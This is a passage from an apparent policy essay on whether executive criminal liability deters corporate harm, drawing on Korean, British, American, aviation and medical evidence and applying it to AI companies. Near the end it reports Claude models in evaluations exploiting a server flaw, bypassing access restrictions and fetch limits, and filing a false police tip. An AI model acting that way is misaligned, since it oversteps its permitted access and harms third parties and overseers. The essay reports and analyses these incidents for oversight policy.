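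Part of the fall may reflect a slump in construction, the most dangerous large industry. Construction starts dropped by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, according to BizHankook, which concludes that nobody can definitively credit the Act with the lower number of construction deaths. But the slump may not explain the whole fall. Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, 589 Industrial Accident Deaths... 1.5% Decrease Amid Construction Slump* reported that construction deaths fell by 8.9% in 2024. The number of construction workers fell by only 2.3%, so deaths per worker fell by about 7%, although those workers may also have spent fewer hours on site.

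The large improvement came in 2026, when deaths in the first nine months fell by 91, or a fifth. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) attributes the drop to stricter inspections and stronger safety efforts at workplaces. About 75 of the 91 were due to a decrease in fatal falls, and inspectors can easily see fall hazards such as a missing guardrail. In manufacturing, where a single factory fire killed 14 people, deaths rose by 10.9%.

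President Lee Jae-myung credited the labour ministry and its inspectors with the fall in industrial accidents, according to Seoul Shinmun's *김영훈 장관 극찬한 李대통령…“산재 감소는 노동자가 노동부 장관한 효과”* (2026). The timing supports him, though he has an interest in praising his own government. Executives at large companies had already faced the threat of prison for four years, and those at small companies for two. The government's campaign was new, and the labour minister had publicly staked his job on reducing deaths, according to Asia Business Daily. One good year could also be partly luck, particularly after the rise in 2025.

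### How often Korean executives go to prison

The Act may have had little effect because executives rarely go to prison under it. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed all 1,252 cases in August 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports the review's main findings.

| | Serious Accidents Punishment Act | Ordinary criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
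| Still under investigation | 73% | Not given |
| Acquittals | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Suspended sentences | 85.7% | 36.5% |
| Average fine | 72.8 million won (about $50,000) | Not given |

The service found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. This is awkward for the Act's supporters because those workplaces came under it last. They could reply that large companies had less room to improve because they already had safety departments.

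More recent convictions follow the same pattern. In the first half of 2026, convictions of 39 executives and managers became final, in cases involving 38 deaths (Korea Pro, *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks*, 2026). Thirty-six received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison. Investigated accidents kill about 300 people every six months. At that pace, about one death in eight would lead to a final conviction, and one in 300 would send someone straight to prison. The odds may rise as prosecutors clear their backlog, but for now they are close to the level that barely changed the executive's decision in the previous section's economic model.

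Prosecutors have had particular trouble in cases against company heads. In February 2026 a court acquitted Jeong Dowon, chairman of the quarry company Sampyo, over a collapse that happened two days after the Act took effect. Prosecutors said he had condoned a dangerous digging method to increase production, but the court found too little evidence. Sampyo also had a separate chief executive who ran its safety organisation and budget, as Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* explains. Park Soonkwan, head of the battery maker Aricell, was sentenced to 15 years over a factory fire that killed 23 people, but in April an appeal court cut his sentence to four years. The court held that safety rules did not expressly require emergency exits on floors without hazardous work. Prosecutors have appealed in both cases.

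Both problems would be worse for AI. An AI company can easily make a head of safety, rather than its founder, directly responsible for the product's safety, and the rules on safe models are much vaguer than the rules on fire exits.

### Korean studies of injuries, spending and paperwork

Park, Woo and Lee made the most careful attempt to isolate the Act's effect. They used national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023 to compare changes at companies the Act covered with changes at smaller ones it did not yet cover. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Disease rates did fall in construction, but many occupational diseases take years to develop, so a law in force for two years is unlikely to be the cause.

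The study has two main weaknesses. It covers only two years of enforcement, during which almost no one went to prison. Small companies also knew that the Act would apply to them from 2024, and if they began preparing early, the comparison would understate the effect on larger ones.

There is less evidence on spending. A study in the *Journal of Asian Economics* by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo found that companies in accident-prone industries received significantly lower environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores after the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* summarises their explanation that companies had to pay for safety staff, certificates and consultants, which left less for long-term investment. This is plausible, but the study measured scores rather than spending. Rating agencies might also have lowered the scores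 because accidents were attracting more publicity.

A survey of 290 companies by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry found that more of them had people in charge of safety a year after the Act took effect. A hundred days after it took effect, 45.2% had a safety department. Yet four in ten still didn't understand the Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year Since Implementation*. The companies had signed up for a webinar on how to respond to the Act, so the average company was probably less prepared.

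Paperwork increased. Staff quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* said that everyone on site was producing documents to protect the chief executive. *중대재해 감축을 위한 위험성평가 실효성 향상 방안 현장 근로자 인식 조사 연구* (2025) surveyed 202 workers in and around Daegu. More than half thought that risk assessments had improved safety, but many described the process as a formality. Small companies may have gained least from the threat of punishment. Experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) warned that harsher penalties cannot help sites that lack the staff and money to improve safety.

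### Senior managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain introduced a different kind of personal liability for senior bank managers. Since March 2016, each senior manager has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. These penalties are not criminal, but Parliament also made it a crime for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone with that offence.

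The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which relied partly on a survey of banks and insurers. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the regulator surveyed only 120 of about 1,500 firms. The firms were also answering the body that supervises them. The survey collected opinions about conduct and did not measure whether misconduct had fallen or whether customers had lost less money.

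Enforcement was rare. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, opened 34 investigations in that time and completed one successful action. Supporters of the regime can answer that it works mainly through supervision, and Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the regulator took the same view. A supervisor who knows which manager is responsible for a problem can ask that manager to fix it without starting a case. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that any effect comes more from the written responsibilities and the supervisor's questions than from the fear of punishment.

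One later case resembles a failed software release at an AI company. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that a supplier was ready. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. The regulator took five years to reach a decision about one executive, even though banking is heavily supervised and has good records.

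The evaluation also reported upfront expenses for firms, and DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* mentions less diverse recruitment as an unintended effect. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its administrative burden while keeping the principle that named managers answer for specific areas. That suggests they thought much of the paperwork contributed little to accountability. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much more banks spent on preventing misconduct because of the regime.

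### Chief executives who sign the accounts

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. Researchers have studied the Act far more than the Korean or British laws, but mostly for its effects on accounts and investment rather than on physical safety.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a mixed effect on company accounts. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined about 8,000 American companies between 1987 and 2005. After the Act, companies made less use of accounting estimates to inflate their reported profits. But they did more real earnings management, such as cutting research or offering discounts just before the end of a quarter. Misstating profits had become riskier, so executives used legal methods to reach the figures they wanted. The study cannot separate the effect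 of requiring executives to certify accounts from that of the Enron scandal, which had made auditors and investors more suspicious at the same time.

Studies of an earlier order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission come closer to isolating the effect of an executive's signature. In the summer of 2002, the order required the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that investors barely reacted when executives signed, but Beverly Hirtle found small rises in the share prices of banks whose executives signed. Neither study measured whether the accounts became more accurate, and most investors probably expected the executives to sign.

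Some evidence suggests that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies more cautious. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that several measures of risk-taking fell at American companies compared with foreign ones. An earlier version compared 4,239 American companies with 989 British ones, according to Treasury & Risk's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007). The American companies had spent a larger share of their assets on research and equipment, but the gap narrowed after the Act, and they kept more cash.

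The Act also gave independent directors a larger role and imposed new rules on internal controls, so the study can't show how much of the change came from executives' liability. Some American companies might have become more careful after the technology crash even without the Act. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley* praises the analysis but urges caution for similar reasons.

Hillier, McColgan and Tsekeris (2021) studied company takeovers in *How did the Sarbanes Oxley Act affect managerial incentives*. Before the Act, executives with more of their pay in shares and options tended to make riskier acquisitions, but this link weakened afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that personal liability can offset the incentive to take risks that share-based pay creates, which matters for AI companies because their leaders often own large stakes. However, the study cannot rule out that other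 changes to pay and accounting rules in those years weakened the link.

Less risk-taking does not necessarily make AI safer. In these studies, cutting research counts as taking less risk, but an AI company's research includes work on why a model deceives people or how to stop it. An executive who fears liability might delay a dangerous release, or might cut spending on the research that would have revealed the danger.

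### Punishment compared with inspection

Criminologists Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined the results of dozens of studies from many industries in a 2014 systematic review and in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence*, published in 2016. They sorted the studies by whether the authorities had passed a law, punished offenders, used regulatory measures such as inspections, or combined several approaches.

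Punishment on its own had no consistent deterrent effect. Regulatory measures had a modest effect on companies, and combinations of measures reduced offending most consistently. Korea's figures fit this pattern, since the largest fall in deaths came when the government added intensive inspections to the existing threat of prison.

The reviews are weaker evidence against imprisoning executives than they appear. Many of the studies concerned fines on companies, and those that looked at individuals often asked managers or business students what they would do in an imaginary situation. Authorities also punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment look ineffective even if those companies would have behaved worse without it. And when a combination of measures works, the studies seldom show which measure was responsible.

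The evidence for inspections is stronger because it includes a study based on random selection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The study covered established industrial hazards, so it does not prove that inspectors could recognize hazards in an AI model.

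### Telegram after Durov's arrest

The clearest change in a technology company's conduct followed the arrest of Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. Telegram's privacy policy had said that it might give the authorities a user's phone number and IP address if a court order confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect. On 23 September, Durov announced that Telegram would disclose the same data about anyone who broke its rules if it received a valid legal request.

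Telegram publishes the number of requests it fulfils, and Durov gave figures for two other countries shortly after the announcement.

| Requests fulfilled in 2024 | France | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 | 75 | 2,461 |
| April to June | 6 | 63 | 2,151 |
| July to September | 210 | 65 | 2,380 |

In the last quarter the French figure rose again, to 673. The stable numbers in Brazil and India suggest that the summer jump in France was not part of a worldwide trend. They also show that Telegram had been answering far more requests in some countries than its written policy implied.

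Durov offered another explanation, saying that more European authorities had begun to send their requests through the correct channel, which EU law required Telegram to provide. The figures can't show whether he was right, because they count only the requests Telegram fulfilled, not those it refused or ignored. But French investigators had complained for years that Telegram did not answer, and they are unlikely to have happened to find the correct channel just as its founder was arrested. The arrest may well have made both Telegram and the authorities use a channel they had neglected.

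The policy change also affected countries that had made no arrests. In the United States, Telegram fulfilled 14 requests in the first nine months of 2024 and 886 in the last three. In December it joined the Internet Watch Foundation's scheme for detecting known images of child abuse, after previously refusing to.

Telegram's response to Durov's arrest is good evidence that arresting a founder can change a company's conduct within weeks. It is much less informative about whether a law deters executives before prosecutors have used it. French complicity law had applied to Durov for years, and the offence of running an unlawful platform had applied since January 2023, but neither had a visible effect. The change was also easy to make, because Telegram only had to answer lawful requests and one man had the power to order it. A chief executive who had to delay a valuable new model would have more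 to lose.

Nobody has shown how much the change at Telegram reduced harm. Handing over data should help the police identify suspects, but drug dealers and people who share abuse images can move to other services. It is also unknown how much the company spent on the change.

### X's restrictions on Grok

X's response to the scandal over Grok's sexual images is the only one of these examples that involves an AI product, but it is the hardest to interpret. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days.

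- On 2 January 2026 Paris prosecutors confirmed that the authorities would investigate, and India's government ordered X to fix the problem.
- On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep documents relating to Grok.
- On 9 January X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers.
- On 10 and 11 January Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On 12 January Ofcom opened its investigation.
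- On 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X announced its restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

So many governments acted within two weeks that nobody can tell from the dates alone which of them persuaded X. France's threat of personal liability is not the most likely explanation. French prosecutors had been investigating X and its senior managers since July 2025, yet X still offered a tool that digitally undressed people on request. Musk was also out of their reach. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, had already cut off the service, and they restored access within weeks after X promised safeguards. Advertisers, app stores and public disgust could have mattered too.

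The French investigation might have added to the pressure, and internal messages could later show how much. An email in which an executive proposed restrictions because of the risk of arrest would be better evidence than any timeline.

The restrictions' effect on harm is uncertain because they were only partly effective in later tests, and there appears to be no comparable estimate of the number of images after 14 January. X has not published what the restrictions cost.

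### How well these examples fit AI companies

| Evidence | What makes the comparison closer | What makes it weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Korean workplaces | Executives set safety budgets, and other people suffer the harm | The hazards are familiar, and the victims are in the same country as the executive |
| British banks | A few large companies run complex systems that outsiders struggle to understand | Banks need a licence, and regulators must approve their senior managers |
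| Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief executives with large shareholdings sign for work that others did | Accountants have detailed standards, but AI developers have no settled test of a safe model |
| Telegram | A founder controls a service with users all over the world | The main problem was users' posts, and cooperation cost little |
| X and Grok | The harm came from an AI product | Several governments acted at once |

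An AI developer may also believe that it will lose the whole market to a faster rival if it takes more care, a risk that a Korean builder who pays for guardrails does not usually face. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies this advantage of being first, along with the risk of insolvency, as a reason AI companies may take too little care even when they are liable for harm. It cites earlier research on airlines and workplaces in which a company's finances affected its safety. The threat of prison would therefore have to be stronger to change a decision about a major release than to make a builder install guardrails or Telegram answer its mail.

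An AI company could respond faster than a factory, and researchers could measure the result more precisely. A company that runs its own model can add a filter in a day, and researchers can use its logs to compare how many harmful requests succeeded before and after the change, without having to wait for data on deaths as Korean researchers do.

Good studies will soon be possible if companies or regulators release the data. Section 99 applies in Britain but not in the United States, so researchers could compare how often the same image tool refuses requests for sexual pictures from users in each country. Italy's new offence covers high-risk systems but usually not general chatbots, so researchers could also compare a company's safety spending on the two kinds of product. They would need figures from before the laws took effect and would have to allow for the EU's fines and its ban on "nudification"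 tools, which began to apply at about the same time.

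## Whether the threat of prosecution makes companies hide known risks

This kind of research depends on companies keeping and releasing records. Critics fear that personal liability gives executives a reason not to do either.

1. Serious offences usually require proof that the executive knew of the danger.
2. Safety tests, memos and incident reports are the best proof of what an executive knew.
3. An executive who fears prison is therefore safer without them.
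4. So the threat of prosecution encourages executives not to test, not to write things down and not to tell anyone.

In the image-tool example, the safety team's report on day 10 puts the chief executive at risk of prosecution. A chief executive who had never hired a safety team might have avoided that risk for months, while users made the same pictures.

But the third step holds only for an executive who will not act on what the tests find. A chief executive who agrees to the fix can later use the test report to prove how quickly the company responded. Test results put executives at the most legal risk when a fix is expensive or only partly works, because the results then prove that the executives knew about the harm that continued.

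Technology companies leave fewer records when they fear lawsuits. In 2008 Google set its internal chat system to delete messages after a day unless staff chose to keep them. Amit Mehta, the federal judge who ruled against Google in an antitrust case in August 2024, criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Nobody at Google faced prison in that case, so the fear of losing money was apparently enough to make the company keep fewer records.

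According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them "incidents" or "harm", and liability for faulty software may make them even less willing to use those terms. This milder form of avoidance gives an executive little protection, because 500 complaints filed as bugs are as good evidence of knowledge as 500 filed as incidents. But it makes the harm harder for outsiders to count.

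### Why a company might stop looking

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made a related argument about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes, but it also uncovers others that the authorities would have missed, and pays a fine for each. If these extra fines exceed the fines it avoids through deterrence, the company saves money by monitoring less.

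If employees commit 100 offences a year and 10% come to light, the company pays 10 fines. If good monitoring cuts the offences to 50 but brings 40% of them to light, the company pays 20. Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million discourages monitoring further, because the 10 extra fines then total $100 million a year instead of $10 million.

In 1997 Arlen and Kraakman proposed high penalties with reductions for companies that try to prevent and report wrongdoing. In the example, a reduction of more than half would make the monitored company's fines lower than the unmonitored company's.

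A reduced penalty for the company does not protect executives who could be prosecuted personally. It may put them at greater risk, because companies often earn leniency by giving prosecutors evidence against individuals, which could include the chief executive's emails. An executive may therefore block a report that would benefit the shareholders, so someone else, such as the independent directors, should decide whether to report.

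### How far the law punishes ignorance and silence

Defenders of personal liability have three replies. The first is that courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so an executive gains little by cancelling a test after an alarming trial run. The rule works against someone who already suspects a particular problem, but it is less effective against someone who arranged years earlier for test results to go only to the lawyers.

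The second reply is that negligence rules punish people for failing to look for risks. Italy's safety offence, for example, covers gross negligence. But executives can still benefit from ignorance if negligence carries a much lighter sentence. Suppose an executive with full records has a 40% chance of a five-year sentence, and one without them has a 20% chance of a two-year sentence. Not having the records cuts the expected sentence from two years to less than five months. It would be better to make skipping the test an offence in itself, as one of the rejected Lords' amendments would have done.

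The third reply is that hiding information is often a crime too. For example, it is a crime to destroy records that Ofcom has requested. Such laws punish people who conceal a report, but not those who made sure that nobody wrote one. Many also apply only after a regulator has asked a question.

Requiring companies to report incidents without being asked fills part of that gap. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that the case for such duties is especially strong in AI because companies know much more than governments about the technology and its risks. The institute's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the European duty uncertain. The European Commission reads "serious incidents" as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines are not binding.

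The penalty for failing to report also has to be high enough to deter companies. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, and they describe the law's move away from liability as deliberate. A company that expected a report to cost it far more than $1 million might prefer to risk the fine.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

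Joe Sullivan, who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, is the best-known technology executive convicted of hiding a problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach, and Sullivan testified to the agency about the company's security. In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again by a similar method. They took the personal details of 57 million customers and information about 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

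As Judge McKeown (2025) recounts in *United States v. Sullivan*, Sullivan and his colleagues then tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but did not tell the general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some was not. In 2017 he told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

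A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan was convicted for covering up the breach, not for failing to prevent it. If he had told the FTC about it, there would have been no cover-up to prosecute, so the case supports the view that silence is riskier than disclosure. But the breach stayed hidden for more than a year and came out only after Uber had changed its chief executive. Discovery may be much less likely at a company whose founder stays in charge.

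The two offences also fit AI incidents poorly. Obstruction required a pending investigation that Sullivan knew about, and misprision required a felony, which the hackers had committed. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and no human had a guilty state of mind, there may be no felony to conceal. An executive who kept quiet about the agent might then commit neither offence, unless another law required a report.

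Sullivan argued that withholding information is not a crime for someone with no duty to disclose it. The appeals court did not decide the point, because it was sure the jury had also found that he caused Uber to break its own duty to disclose. The argument therefore may not protect executives whose companies have such a duty.

Many security officers sympathised with him, and dozens wrote to the sentencing judge. Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in the appeal. In a 2024 survey of 400 senior IT staff by BlackFog, a security company, 70% said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job. About a third thought security chiefs faced trouble inside the company if they reported failings and prosecution if they didn't.

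One of their reasonable complaints is that prosecutors charged the security chief but not Kalanick, who had known about the agreement with the hackers. But a survey of opinions cannot show whether companies now disclose fewer breaches, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### Incident reports in aviation

Aviation provides better evidence because authorities have counted reports before and after the rules changed. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

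A 2001 Danish law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, but kept the reports confidential and barred the authorities from prosecuting people based on what they reported. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that revealing a report became an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, counted 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. A Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, also described a clear improvement after two years.

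That is a 65-fold increase, but it cannot all be attributed to immunity, because the law also made reporting compulsory and confidential. The earlier fall followed publicity rather than prosecutions, so confidentiality may have mattered as much as immunity.

A Dutch case isolates the effect of prosecution somewhat better. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, Moxon writes, reports from controllers then fell by 50%. The head of the Dutch air traffic service, who had an interest in protecting his staff, said the service was still suffering as a result.

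Other European evidence is weaker. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, confirmed that most of the voluntary incident reports it received came from pilots. This raised the worry that some air traffic controllers were not reporting incidents because they feared their employers or the law, but pilots may instead have noticed more incidents.

The EU adopted a more limited version of the Danish approach in Regulation 376/2014. Aviation staff must report serious occurrences within 72 hours, and employers may not punish them for what they report. Member states must generally not prosecute unintentional breaches they learn about only from such a report, but national criminal law takes precedence over this rule. The protection also excludes wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility.

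Laursen (2026), in *How to set up a reporting system*, told an ICAO meeting that "you can learn or you can blame". The European rule shows that a legislature can do some of both. It protects a controller who made a slip, but would not protect an airline executive who read about an obvious danger and refused to deal with it. The aviation evidence is a good argument for protecting testers and engineers at AI companies, but a weak one for protecting the chief executive on day 20.

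### Medical errors

Studies of hospitals suggest that fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report errors. Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues (2008) surveyed 338 doctors at American teaching hospitals. While 73% said they would report a hypothetical error that caused minor harm, only 18% had ever reported a real one, and another 17% admitted failing to. Only 55% knew how to report an error. An AI company could teach its staff how to report risks without any change in the law.

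Thomas Gallagher and colleagues (2006) compared 2,637 American and Canadian doctors, who work under different malpractice systems, and found that the two groups had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors. The researchers suspected that medical culture might be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than the fear of lawsuits.

Being open about errors can reduce legal risk. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, according to Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010). Some of the fall may reflect a wider decline in malpractice claims in Michigan. The hospitals could also settle claims with money, which would not end a criminal prosecution.

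### Anthropic's report and the call to prosecute

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude.

- Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website.
- Working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
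- Using link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch from the web.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

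In one case on 18 July, a Claude model that had been asked to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The day after the report, Sanders (2026) responded, "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law". Taken literally, this would punish executives regardless of what they knew. Companies would have one less reason to avoid testing, because prosecutors would no longer need to prove knowledge. But they would have a stronger reason not to disclose what they find, because publishing a report like Anthropic's would come close to confessing.

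Philadelphia's police complained about a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. According to International Business Times' *Sanders Calls For Criminal Prosecution of AI CEOs* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. The threat of punishment for late reporting could shorten the nine days, but only better monitoring could shorten the 72, and Arlen feared that liability would discourage monitoring.

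None of this proves that the threat of prosecution has silenced AI companies. Legal pressure was already rising when Anthropic published. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a campaign group had sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. Senators Hawley and Murphy had announced their bill on 1 October. But Anthropic considered the incidents it published much less severe than those it had disclosed in July and September, so they were easier to admit. Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies did not disclose. To test the effect properly, independent evaluators would need to search companies' logs and compare the incidents they found with those the companies had published, both before and after a change in the law.

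People in the industry disagree about how liability relates to openness. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley pressed for strict liability for developers, while Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, called for more public disclosure. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind blamed staff silence on confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation by their employers, not fear of prosecution.

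Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* argues that civil claims can also keep information from the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company harmed by someone else's AI has recovered its losses privately. A criminal trial would make at least some of the evidence public.

### When the law makes people report on themselves

A duty to report can conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to give testimony that could help convict them, but it does not protect companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company's president had to hand over its records even if they incriminated him, but that prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had personally produced them.

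European human rights law makes a similar distinction between compelled answers and documents. Government inspectors investigating a takeover by the brewer Guinness used legal powers to make its chief executive, Ernest Saunders, answer questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to the jury. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using the answers this way had made his trial unfair. It added that the right against self-incrimination generally does not cover documents that exist independently of the suspect's will.

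The safety team's report on day 10 is such a document, so a regulator could demand it from the company. The chief executive could still refuse to tell a prosecutor what they thought when they read it. A law that forced the chief executive to write and sign a new account of their own mistakes would be harder to defend in court. Legislatures can avoid most of this problem by placing the reporting duty on the company and letting another employee write the report.

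They can also compel individuals to speak by granting use immunity, which stops prosecutors from using what a person was forced to say. American law requires the immunity to also cover any evidence the statement leads to, which can make it hard to prosecute that person later. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under such immunity. An appeal court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

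### Four ways to protect openness

| Design | What it would do on day 10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use immunity for reports | Let testers tell a regulator about the pictures without fear that prosecutors will use the report against them | Can complicate a later prosecution |
| Leniency for self-reporting | Offer the company a lower penalty if it reports the pictures and installs the fix | May do nothing for the executive who makes the decision |
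| Whistleblower protection | Let a member of the safety team go to the regulator without losing their job | Depends on someone being willing to come forward |
| Outside evaluators | Put the test results in front of someone the chief executive does not employ | Depends on what the evaluator may see and publish |

Use immunity should cover the report but not the harm. If the chief executive reported the pictures on day 10, prosecutors could not use that report, but the refusal on day 20 would be a new decision with no immunity. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, goes much further. It would shield developers from liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, which cites WIRED. ARI's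 *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity should, in principle, encourage companies to be fully open. But a company could qualify for the bill's immunity by publishing a thorough-looking report even if its engineering was careless.

Leniency has worked well against cartels. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins, and to executives who confess with the company. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members race to confess because each fears that another will do so first. An AI company that hides a risk has no other company to race, although its chief executive might fear that an engineer will report the risk first.

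Leniency also seems to encourage disclosure only when companies face a credible threat of punishment. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied an American programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations. Sites were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Removing the threat of punishment altogether could therefore make companies less open, because executives who face no punishment gain little from immunity.

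Whistleblower protection is the best remedy when an executive withholds a report of a known risk. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at the largest developers who report catastrophic dangers, but sexual images would not count as one. The image tool's safety team would have to rely on the state's general law protecting employees who report suspected crimes. Neither law helps if the company never ran a test, because employees would have nothing to report.

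Outside evaluators reduce that problem because they can run tests the company would rather avoid. In September Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its cybersecurity incidents for eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. But a company that grants access by contract can decline to renew it. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research recommended requiring companies to accept embedded evaluations and preserve their agents' written reasoning, Roll Call reported. If those logs were preserved, an executive would have less to gain from telling staff not to write things down.

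Evaluators could lose the staff's trust if they passed everything they heard to prosecutors. To avoid this, they could keep individual engineers' mistakes confidential but tell the regulator about any serious danger the company hasn't fixed within a set period. With a ten-day period, the regulator would learn about the image tool on day 20, even if no one at the company wanted it to.
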